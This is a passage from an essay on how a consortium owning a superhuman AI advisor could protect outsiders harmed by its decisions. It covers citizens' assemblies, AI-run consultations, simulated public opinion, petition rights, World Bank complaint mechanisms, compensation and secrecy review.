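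The organisers presented the members' declaration on the first day of COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. Senior figures, including the UN secretary-general, praised the initiative. But neither the conference nor any government formally endorsed the recommendations, as Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues (2025) report in *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence*. Governments had done much of their negotiating before the conference opened. The organisers had also decided not to seek formal endorsement from the UN climate body because they wanted to stay independent of powerful institutions. They avoided steering members towards coal, although they expected it to be a major topic in Glasgow. These choices protected the assembly from manipulation but made its recommendations easy to ignore.

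A second global assembly, on food and climate, began on 17 January 2026. Its 105 members came from more than 60 countries and met online for 42 hours. They agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85 per cent support, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026). Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the discussions. Rich Wilson, who wrote the article and helped to start the 2021 assembly, says that nobody engineered this change. He may be right, but the members all heard the same evidence, and the rise in support doesn't show whether that evidence was balanced.

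This assembly had closer links with governments. Brazil, which presided over the COP30 climate conference, supported it. According to a PR Newswire release, *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025), the findings would be formally presented at UN talks in Bonn. The promised hearing is an improvement on 2021, but it doesn't oblige governments to act on the findings, and Wilson leaves open whether they will.

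### How many places D would get

The 2021 lottery missed the Bahamas, Haiti and the Pacific islands, which are among the places that climate change affects most. Australia had no member either. Simple arithmetic explains why this happens. If a country has a share s of the world's people and the lottery draws n people independently, the country gets ns places on average, and its chance of getting none is (1 − s)ⁿ. In the cooling example, with 8,200 million people in the world, this gives:

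| | D, with 200 million people | A country in E with 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average places out of 100 | 2.4 | 0.12 |
| Chance of no place out of 100 | 8% | 89% |
| Average places out of 1,000 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Chance of no place out of 1,000 | practically nil | 30% |

A larger assembly avoids leaving D out entirely, but it doesn't change D's share of the votes. Excluding the members' own citizens doesn't help much either. In an assembly of 100 non-members, D would have about three places and E about 97, so most of the people chosen to speak for outsiders would gain from the plan.

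The organisers in 2026 partly corrected for this by adjusting the lottery so that regions threatened by climate change were slightly over-represented (*Climate and food from a global perspective*, 2026). The consortium could go further and reserve 25 of 100 places for D, about ten times its share of the world's population.

This would change the discussion more than the vote. The 2021 assembly did most of its work in groups of four to six. If the consortium divided 100 people into 20 groups of five, two members from D could join at most two groups, and the other 18 would discuss D's harvests with nobody who depended on them. With 25 members from D, every group could include at least one. But if everyone voted in their own interest, the plan would still pass by 75 to 25.

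The extra places would matter more if the assembly needed broad agreement. If it could approve a plan only with 85 per cent support, 16 members from D could block it, while two could not. Some people will object, with some justification, that the consortium has fixed the result by choosing the number of places. One answer is to publish the votes of D's members separately. The governing body could still go ahead, but it couldn't describe the plan as the will of humanity without admitting that 24 of the 25 people from D had opposed it.

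The separate result would only be a rough guide to opinion in D. For a random sample of 25 people, the margin of error is usually about 20 percentage points either way, and the result would be even less reliable if hosts recruited their friends. In *Global assemblies*, the Global Citizens' Assembly defends its size of only about 100 members as small enough for meaningful discussion. That is a reasonable aim, but a survey of 1,000 people in D would show much more accurately how many of them object. The assembly could then concentrate on why they object and what might change their minds.

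### Assemblies on AI and the power to give them

Several organisations have tried similar methods on questions about AI. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) reports that 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals, alongside a survey of 734 people. According to Hélène Landemore in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries joined Meta's online discussions of bullying in virtual reality in 2022, and more than 1,000 people from several countries took part in each of two later Meta forums on generative AI.

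In each of Meta's forums, the company whose product was under discussion also decided what to ask. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for describing how much power such an organisation gives up:

| Level | What the assembly, or a similar process, can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since the organisation decides alone |
| 1 | Inform the organisation's decision |
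| 2 | Write a decision that takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Make a binding decision |
| 4 | Make binding decisions whenever an agreed condition is met, without waiting for the organisation to call it |
| 5 | Also decide when and how such processes take place |

The 2021 climate assembly arguably fell short of level 1, because no authority had asked for its advice. The automatic trigger at level 4 is the most useful idea for the cooling plan. The charter could require an assembly whenever the advisor forecasts serious harm to a non-member, so A, B and C couldn't avoid one by not calling it.

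Giving an assembly more power might not help D. A binding assembly with two members from D would probably approve the plan, and D would find it harder to fight a decision that seemed to come from the whole world. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the scale is risky when the process is poor, for example unrepresentative or easy to manipulate. D would be safest with an assembly that had extra places for D's people and could block a plan but not impose one.

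Other campaigners want assemblies to have a much larger role. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes an assembly that would represent humanity's diversity, be independent of AI companies and national governments, and set the pace of AI development. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that issued a white paper in 2026, wants citizens' deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. A worldwide assembly would be easier to justify for the speed of AI development than for the cooling plan, because everybody has a large stake in how fast AI develops.

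### Consultations that AI runs

An AI can talk to far more people than a facilitator can. Landemore reports that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users of its Claude models, in 159 countries and 70 languages, in one week. D's proportional share of a group that size would be about 2,000 people. But D's farmers might use such a product much less than its city-dwellers, which would leave them underrepresented even in a large sample.

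Landemore would use such a consultation as the first of three steps towards a global constitution for AI. Within months, models would turn the public's answers into a draft statement of what people want from AI. People would then discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators. Finally, countries would hold their own assemblies and, where possible, referendums, and a global assembly would approve, amend or replace the text. If AI advances too quickly for the later steps, the world would at least have the draft. Landemore accepts that this draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and later generations corrected the exclusion. D may find this less reassuring, since later changes to the text would not undo a failed harvest.

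Some evidence suggests that AI can help with the discussion itself. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) reviews several early experiments. In one, people wrote their opinions privately, and a model aimed to draft statements that as many of them as possible would endorse. Participants preferred these to human-written statements, and their views moved closer together. In another, a model suggested more polite wording to Americans who disagreed about gun control. They accepted it about two-thirds of the time, and when they did, the conversations improved. A model that joined mixed-gender groups of Afghan citizens increased the range of ideas the women contributed.

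A statement that most people endorse can still leave out the people with the most to lose. In a worldwide consultation on the cooling plan, a statement like "cool the planet carefully" would attract wide support but might not mention D's rains. Summerfield and colleagues describe another method, which produces several statements to represent the different opinions in a group. This is better for minorities, but only if they are large enough. If every like-minded group with at least 5 per cent of the participants got its own statement, D, with 2.4 per cent, would still not get one. The rule would need an exception for groups that the plan would seriously harm.

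D would also want to know who wrote the summary. Landemore points out that if one model writes it, people can trace the whole process to the company that built the model, which has an interest in the result. Having several models write it through dialogue would at least leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned, though a few companies would control all the models. A simpler check is to publish the original answers, with names removed, so that D's own researchers can see what the summary left out.

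### Models that predict what outsiders think

The consortium could skip the conversation and instead give a model surveys and writing from D, ask it to answer as thousands of different people there would, and add up the answers. Within minutes, the governing body could forecast D's opinion on any proposal, including secret ones that it couldn't put to a real assembly.

Current models have values that might distort such a forecast. Landemore describes an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with World Values Survey data from 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth, and the models tended to reduce the world's moral diversity. This doesn't show how well they would predict other people's answers, because a person can hold unusual opinions and still know what the neighbours think. Summerfield and colleagues report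 that earlier models readily expressed the views of Republicans or Democrats when researchers asked them to, but tended to produce caricatures without careful instructions. A caricature of D's farmers might correctly show that they are opposed but miss the terms on which they would agree.

The more ordinary danger is that the model learns from text that doesn't represent D's population. Suppose half of D's people are farmers and half live in cities, and 90 per cent of the farmers oppose the plan but only 30 per cent of the city-dwellers do. Overall, 60 per cent of D is against it. If city-dwellers wrote nine-tenths of the text from D that the model learned from, and nothing corrected for this, the model would predict 36 per cent opposition and wrongly conclude that D was in favour. A random survey of 1,000 people would expose the mistake, since its margin of error is only about 3 points.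 The consortium should therefore test the model against surveys that were not in its training data, and check its predictions for farmers and city-dwellers separately, because errors about two groups can cancel out in the average.

A superhuman advisor might pass every such test, but using it as the model would be risky. The members own the advisor and write its instructions, so the cooling plan and D's reaction to it would come from the same source. If the advisor underestimated the damage to the harvests, the farmers it simulated would probably underestimate it too, and a serious mistake would look like an estimate that two independent sources had confirmed. D could reduce this risk by choosing the survey data, helping to write the instructions and having a rival model repeat the exercise.

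Accuracy creates a different problem, because a model good enough to speak for D's people can also predict the smallest payment they would accept for their rains. The members could use the model to prepare for negotiations with D, which would have no such model of them, so D might reasonably prefer a less accurate model or none at all.

It is also unclear whether the model should predict what people think now or what they would think after studying the question. These can differ greatly. In the 2026 food assembly, support for one position changed by 29 points after weeks of discussion. The advisor could try to predict the later opinion, but only a real discussion in D could check the forecast. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't be consent, just as a friend who correctly predicts that you would lend her your car still has to ask.

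The safest rule is to let modelled opinions count against a plan but never for it. If the model predicts that D's farmers would object, the governing body has a reason to stop and ask them, and it should still ask them if the model predicts that they would agree. This gives members little reason to bias the model toward their plans, and it preserves the model's main advantage, its ability to reveal objections that nobody on the governing body had thought of.

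### Whether inclusion makes people accept the result

Supporters of these arrangements often argue that people accept decisions more readily if somebody has represented them, but the evidence from international organisations is less encouraging. *Does stakeholder involvement foster democratic legitimacy in international organizations?* (Agné, Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2015) reports a survey of civil-society groups and other organisations with differing levels of involvement in international bodies. The more involved groups did not regard those bodies as more democratically legitimate. Because this was a survey rather than an experiment, the groups that sought the most involvement may have been the most critical to begin with. It also measured the opinions of organised groups, and a farmer who had never dealt with the consortium might react differently.

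Members of the 2021 assembly had a mixed reaction to taking part. *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Mellier and Wilson, 2023) reports that the share who felt they had a great deal of influence over the crisis rose by 17.6 percentage points. But Conway-Lamb and colleagues found that confidence in the assembly fell. At the start, about 70 per cent of members thought it would make at least a considerable difference, but after COP26 only a little over half did. The organisers later admitted they had raised expectations too high. Neither finding shows what the rest of the world thought, and few civil-society groups had heard of the assembly.

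The consortium could test the effect on D's public before choosing an arrangement. It could divide a random sample of people in D into four groups and describe the same decision to each, varying only whether people from D had taken part and whether the governing body had followed their advice. If taking part raised approval even when the body ignored the advice, the members could make the cooling plan more popular by including people from D without listening to them, and D's farmers would have good reason to distrust the arrangement.

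## Set duties, complaint rights and compensation for people without a vote

D's people could have some protection even if no trustee, assembly or anyone else speaks for them in the governing body. The consortium could have a duty to warn them before it asks a question that might harm them, reply to their objections, investigate their complaints and compensate them for losses. Theorists who deny that being affected entitles people to a vote can still support all of these duties.

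They argue that a decision-maker must weigh people's interests and justify the result to them because the decision affects them, but that a vote requires something more, such as membership of the group for which the decision-maker acts. A judge, for example, owes both sides in a lawsuit a hearing and reasons for the verdict. The losing side may have more at stake than anybody else in the country, but it has no claim to help decide the case. Fung and Gray list a duty to review effects on outsiders, which is weaker than a vote but may be enough to get outsiders' interests considered.

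An obvious objection is that powerful people can consider an interest and then ignore it. For example, the World Bank Group's private-investment arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), had put money into Cambodian microfinance, and the group's watchdog for such investments spent years investigating the harm to borrowers, some of whom had lost their land. The watchdog found against IFC, but the group's board rejected its findings in June 2026, according to Accountability Counsel's *World Bank Board Destroys Trust in Its Accountability System* (2026). *Statement on CAO Cambodia Microfinance*, by another campaign group, Both ENDS, adds that IFC refused to submit the action plan that the watchdog's rules required. The borrowers got a hearing and a favourable finding, but had no way to make the board act on it.

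A vote can be just as useless, though. D would lose a worldwide vote on the cooling plan by a wide margin, but a rule that stopped the members from going ahead until they had answered D would at least delay them. The value of each protection therefore depends on what happens to members who ignore it.

### A warning before the question

Before putting a question to the advisor, the governing body's staff could publish a statement of how the likely answers would affect people outside A, B and C, wait perhaps 60 days for objections, and reply to the serious ones with reasons. Nobody could do this thousands of times a day, so the charter would have to list the sensitive subjects that require it, such as climate and disease, and the advisor could flag other risky questions.

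One statement may not be enough. A question about cooling the climate could lead to planting trees or to putting sulphur in the upper atmosphere, and nobody knows which until the advisor answers. The first statement could tell D only that its rains might be at risk, so D would need a second one, with a proper forecast, before the members adopted a plan.

Governments already do something similar for dams and power stations. Under the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty mainly among European countries, a state planning a project that is likely to do significant harm across a border must notify its neighbour and let the neighbour's public comment. It must take the comments into account, but the neighbour cannot veto the project.

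The Rogun dam in Tajikistan shows why timing matters. It stands upstream of Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, on a tributary of the river that irrigates both. In December 2024 the World Bank approved a grant of $350 million towards the dam's total cost of $6.29 billion. Two people from the downstream countries then complained that filling the reservoir would take at least a quarter of the water now reaching the river's delta, over 13 to 16 years, and that nobody had meaningfully consulted their communities. The bank's managers replied that the environmental assessments were nearly final and that Tajikistan had signed agreements to respect existing water shares. But the Inspection Panel (2025), the bank's complaint body, pointed out that several assessments were still unfinished six months after the grant. The dam had been producing electricity since 2018. If the consortium's statement came as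 late as this, D would be commenting on a plan that the members had already paid for.

The two complainants asked the Panel to keep their names secret and explained that local organisations were too afraid of retaliation to represent them. People in D might have similar fears about their own government, so the consortium shouldn't treat a lack of objections as agreement.

### A right to an answer

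An effect statement covers only the harms that the governing body's staff have thought of. A right to petition would let outsiders raise harms the staff missed. *Listen up! In defence of a robust right to petition* (2025) notes that few political rights are as old or as widespread in law, but philosophers have rarely examined its content or justification.

Petitions appeal to people without votes because they can oblige somebody to reply. According to the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, assemblies in Britain's American colonies often sent petitions to a committee and always answered them, though they did not grant every one. In 1774 the First Continental Congress declared that prosecuting people for petitioning the king was illegal. D's people would need both a reply to their petitions and protection from prosecution for sending them.

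If a governing body only has a duty to answer petitions, it could send a form letter. A stronger right would let petitioners put one question of their choice to the advisor and require the governing body to publish the answer. If D's farmers asked about their incomes, the members would have to defend the cooling plan against a forecast from their own advisor.

The number of signatures required also matters. If a petition needed signatures from 1 per cent of the world's people, or 82 million, 41 per cent of everyone in D would have to sign. If it needed 1 per cent of the people in any single country, D would need 2 million signatures, which a national campaign might collect. A country of 10 million people would need only 100,000, so the governing body might have to answer many petitions about minor matters. That seems acceptable, since answering an unnecessary petition is a much smaller burden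 than losing a harvest.

### From complaint to remedy at the World Bank

A petition goes to the people whose decision it challenges, so D would also want somebody independent to complain to. The best-known model is the Inspection Panel, which the World Bank created in 1993. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) traces it to protests by communities that the bank's projects had displaced, notably in India's Narmada valley. The Inspection Panel's *IPN Operating Procedures* (2025) and the World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) describe a process that runs roughly like this:

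1. People complain that the bank has harmed them, or probably will, by breaking its own policies. They must already have raised the problem with the bank's managers.
2. The Panel decides whether to register the complaint, and the managers respond to it.
3. The Panel checks that the complaint is eligible and recommends for or against an investigation.
4. The bank's board decides whether to allow the investigation.
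5. If it does, a separate service has 30 working days to offer mediation. The two sides then have a year to reach an agreement, or 18 months at most.
6. If they don't agree, the Panel investigates and reports on whether the bank broke its policies and caused harm.
7. The managers write an action plan, which the board has to approve.

The board can therefore stop a case before the investigation starts. The Panel can't recommend a remedy even when it finds that the bank broke its own rules, and it has only limited power to check that the managers carry out their plan. The managers report on their own progress twice a year, most recently in the World Bank's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025).

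By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, or about six a year. Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, law professors who helped set up the Panel, give these figures in Inter Press Service's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). In the 2025 financial year the Panel received eight complaints and registered six, according to its *Agility and Resilience During Change*. Not every registered complaint is investigated. In April 2026 the board approved an investigation of a cyclone-recovery project in Mozambique but accepted the Panel's advice not to investigate a forest-emissions project in Indonesia, according to the Inspection Panel's *News* page. The Task Force found that people often don't know the bank is paying for a project, and borrowing governments have no duty to tell them that the Panel exists, so the low number of complaints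 doesn't show that the bank rarely harms anyone.

Some cases have changed the bank's behaviour well beyond one project. After the Panel investigated gender-based violence linked to projects in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the bank hired experts and wrote new internal guidelines. Gonzalo Castro de la Mata, then the Panel's chairman, told Devex in a Q&A that policy changes were the Panel's greatest legacy. Such changes may help people affected by later projects more than those who complained.

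The record on individual remedies is poorer. *Accountability in action or inaction* (Accountability Counsel, 2025) covers all 2,270 complaints made to 16 such bodies up to 2022. Only 15 per cent of closed complaints led to any identifiable commitment, and 10 per cent to one that the bank or its client completed. Among complaints that met the eligibility rules, the figures were 46 and 31 per cent. So more than half of eligible complaints led to no commitment, but where there were commitments, at least one was completed in about two-thirds of cases. Information about remedies in the World Bank Panel's cases comes from the bank's managers, and in most cases nobody independent has verified it.

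### Why the Panel would turn D away

The Rogun complainants reached the fourth step. In June 2025 the Panel recommended an investigation, citing earlier cases in which it had accepted complaints from people downstream of a borrowing country. In November the board ruled the complaint ineligible without judging its merits, and the Panel closed the case, according to the Inspection Panel's *Sustainable Financing for Rogun Hydropower Project* page. The Times of Central Asia's *Environmental Groups Criticize World Bank's Decision on Rogun Dam Complaint* (2025) reports that the board rejected the complaint because only citizens of the country receiving the money can ask for an investigation. UNCCD, the United Nations body on desertification, describes the rule slightly differently, as requiring at least two affected people who live in the borrower's territory, which also excludes people across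 the border.

The refusal was especially awkward because the Panel had earlier said that people could complain again if the bank ever financed the dam's construction. It said this in 2010, when it considered a complaint from Uzbekistan about the same dam and decided against an investigation, partly because the bank was then paying only for studies. The two frightened villagers would have to depend on governments that they didn't dare to criticise if disputes over a shared river were left to treaties, as a defender of the board could argue they should be.

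D is in the same position as the people downstream of Rogun, because A, B and C would be the consortium's "territory" and the harm would fall outside it. A complaint body for the advisor would have to accept complaints from anyone, wherever they lived. It should also be able to start an investigation without the governing body's permission and suspend a plan while it investigates. The Rogun complainants waited more than eight months before their complaint was refused, and D could lose a harvest in that time.

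The Panel also judges the bank only by the bank's own policies. If the consortium's charter contained no rule about harm to outsiders, the members could ruin D's farms and still pass an inspection. A duty to publish effect statements would give the investigators a rule to enforce.

The members could also weaken the complaint body later by reorganising it. In June 2026 the World Bank Group's boards voted to merge the Panel with two related bodies under a single director general. The World Bank (2026) says the new body will report directly to the boards and a principle of "non-regression" will guide its rules, but nobody has written those rules yet. Bradlow and Hunter had wanted to keep a panel of three for investigations because three people can resist pressure better than one. Any change to the body that hears complaints from non-members of the consortium should at least require the non-members'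 agreement.

### What the members would owe D

Goodin thought a worldwide vote ideal but impractical, and suggested that international law could instead require compensation for people whose interests a decision affects. A state that can't give outsiders the means to protect themselves can at least pay for the damage. The whole world would have to agree on the law, since otherwise the state that did the damage could decide how much it owed. Compensation would also give A, B and C a selfish reason to care about D's harvests before they voted.

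Suppose again that the cooling plan costs each person in D $200 a year and is worth $10 a year to each person elsewhere. D loses $40 billion a year, and the rest of the world gains $80 billion. The winners could compensate D in full and still keep half their gains.

But $70 billion of those gains go to E, which the consortium can't tax. The members gain only $10 billion, so if they paid D's whole bill they would lose $30 billion a year. If they split the bill the way they split the advisor's cost, each person would pay $60 in A, $120 in B and $8 in C. People in C would still gain $2 each overall, but A and B would have good reason to drop the plan unless E volunteered to contribute. If they dropped it, D would keep its rains even though it has no vote.

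The members might prefer to settle the debt with one payment. This table shows how much money, invested at each rate of interest, would pay D $40 billion a year:

| How long the rains stay weak | 1% interest | 3% interest | 5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | $1.0 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| Permanently | $4.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $0.8 trillion |

Every figure is higher than the $500 billion the advisor might cost. The choice of interest rate matters most when the harm is permanent, and whoever chose it could cut D's compensation by trillions of dollars. The money also has to reach the people who bear the loss. If half of D's people farm and they bear all of it, each farmer should receive $400 a year, but D's government might spend the money in the capital.

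Annual payments work reasonably well when the harm is reversible, because the members can stop the plan if the bill grows too large, and the payments end once the rains recover. If the rains never recover, the members would owe D the same payments for ever, even if they stopped the plan, and a parliament elected in forty years might refuse to pay for a plan it never approved.

The members could put the money into a fund beforehand, but the fund would probably be too small. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the plan permanently halves incomes in D, from $2,000 to $1,000. The loss would be $200 billion a year, worth about $6.7 trillion at 3 per cent interest, so the expected loss is about $330 billion. An insurer that covers thousands of separate houses can safely hold roughly the expected loss, because the houses won't all burn down in the same year. But everyone in D depends on the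 same monsoon, and if it failed, a fund of $330 billion would cover only a twentieth of the loss. To be sure of paying in full, the members would have to set aside all $6.7 trillion.

Compensation is a good remedy if D's battery makers lose customers to a new design. But no sum would compensate people who had died in a famine, and money might not bring families back to a village they had left. So D needs the power to stop a plan that might permanently change the climate before it starts.

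### Access to the advisor as redress

The members could offer D guaranteed use of the advisor, which only they can provide. D's scientists could ask for crops that need less rain, and its hospitals could ask any question. If the advisor had spare capacity, the members would give up very little. D's total income is $400 billion a year, so access would have to raise it by 10 per cent to make up for the lost harvests. A superhuman advisor might achieve that, though perhaps not before the first bad harvest.

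The Rogun project is a loose parallel. It aims to supply clean electricity elsewhere in Central Asia as well as in Tajikistan, and the World Bank is helping to set up a programme to share the dam's benefits. Cheaper power could help a factory in Uzbekistan but wouldn't replace the water in a farmer's canal. Access to the advisor might similarly enrich D's cities but do much less for its farmers.

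Access counts as redress only if D wouldn't have had it anyway. If the consortium already sold answers to everyone at a fair price, D would be accepting damaged harvests in return for something it could buy. Access also makes D more dependent on the members, who could threaten to withdraw it the next time D complained. The charter should therefore forbid the governing body from suspending access during a dispute. Even with that rule, giving D access before any harm occurred would be better, because its scientists could still use the advisor to look for a safer plan.

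### When a warning would give the secret away

All of these protections work only if the consortium can tell people what it is doing. Suppose the members want to ask the advisor whether a common poultry virus could start a human pandemic, so that they can prepare a vaccine. Everyone in D and E has a great deal at stake. But a terrorist group could learn from a public effect statement which virus to study, even before the advisor answered.

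The members could ask the question now and publish the statement once the vaccine was ready. Outsiders would learn of the decision too late to prevent it, but officials who know that critics will read their reasons in two years have some incentive to be careful. The governing body shouldn't be able to extend the deadline alone, because it will nearly always find a reason for another year of secrecy. Delaying publication is a good solution when defenders just need time to repair something, but it doesn't help people who die in the meantime.

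Alternatively, the members could show everything to a few reviewers from non-member states, who would swear to keep it secret and could object before anyone asked the question. The number of reviewers would have to be small. If each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with five reviewers and 33 per cent with 20. With one from each of 190 countries, it is 98 per cent. Most countries would therefore have no reviewer, and the members would be tempted to choose reviewers who were unlikely to object.

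Non-members should instead choose the reviewers for fixed terms, so that the governing body couldn't punish reviewers for objecting by cutting off their access to secrets. The reviewers still couldn't consult the people they were protecting or explain a decision to them. They would also need the power to suspend a question, because the governing body could easily ignore an objection that nobody else heard.

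The governing body could also refuse to ask. This is the only one of the three choices it can fully reverse, because it can ask later but can't make people forget an answer. If it refuses, nobody gets the vaccine, and the virus might still mutate naturally. Someone else may also find the answer anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI independently found the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, so restraint by one company would not have prevented the discovery.

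For the poultry virus, it is probably best to let the reviewers see the question first and publish the statement later. If the reviewers conclude that somebody could misuse the answer before a vaccine was ready, the governing body should refuse to ask the question, at least for now. It should also refuse if they can't agree, unless there is good evidence that somebody else is close to the same discovery.

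The reviewers should also be able to reject secrecy claims, because members who wanted to avoid objections could call almost any question dangerous. A forecast of weaker rains in D might help a few grain traders make money, but nobody could use it as a weapon, so the reviewers should order the governing body to publish it.
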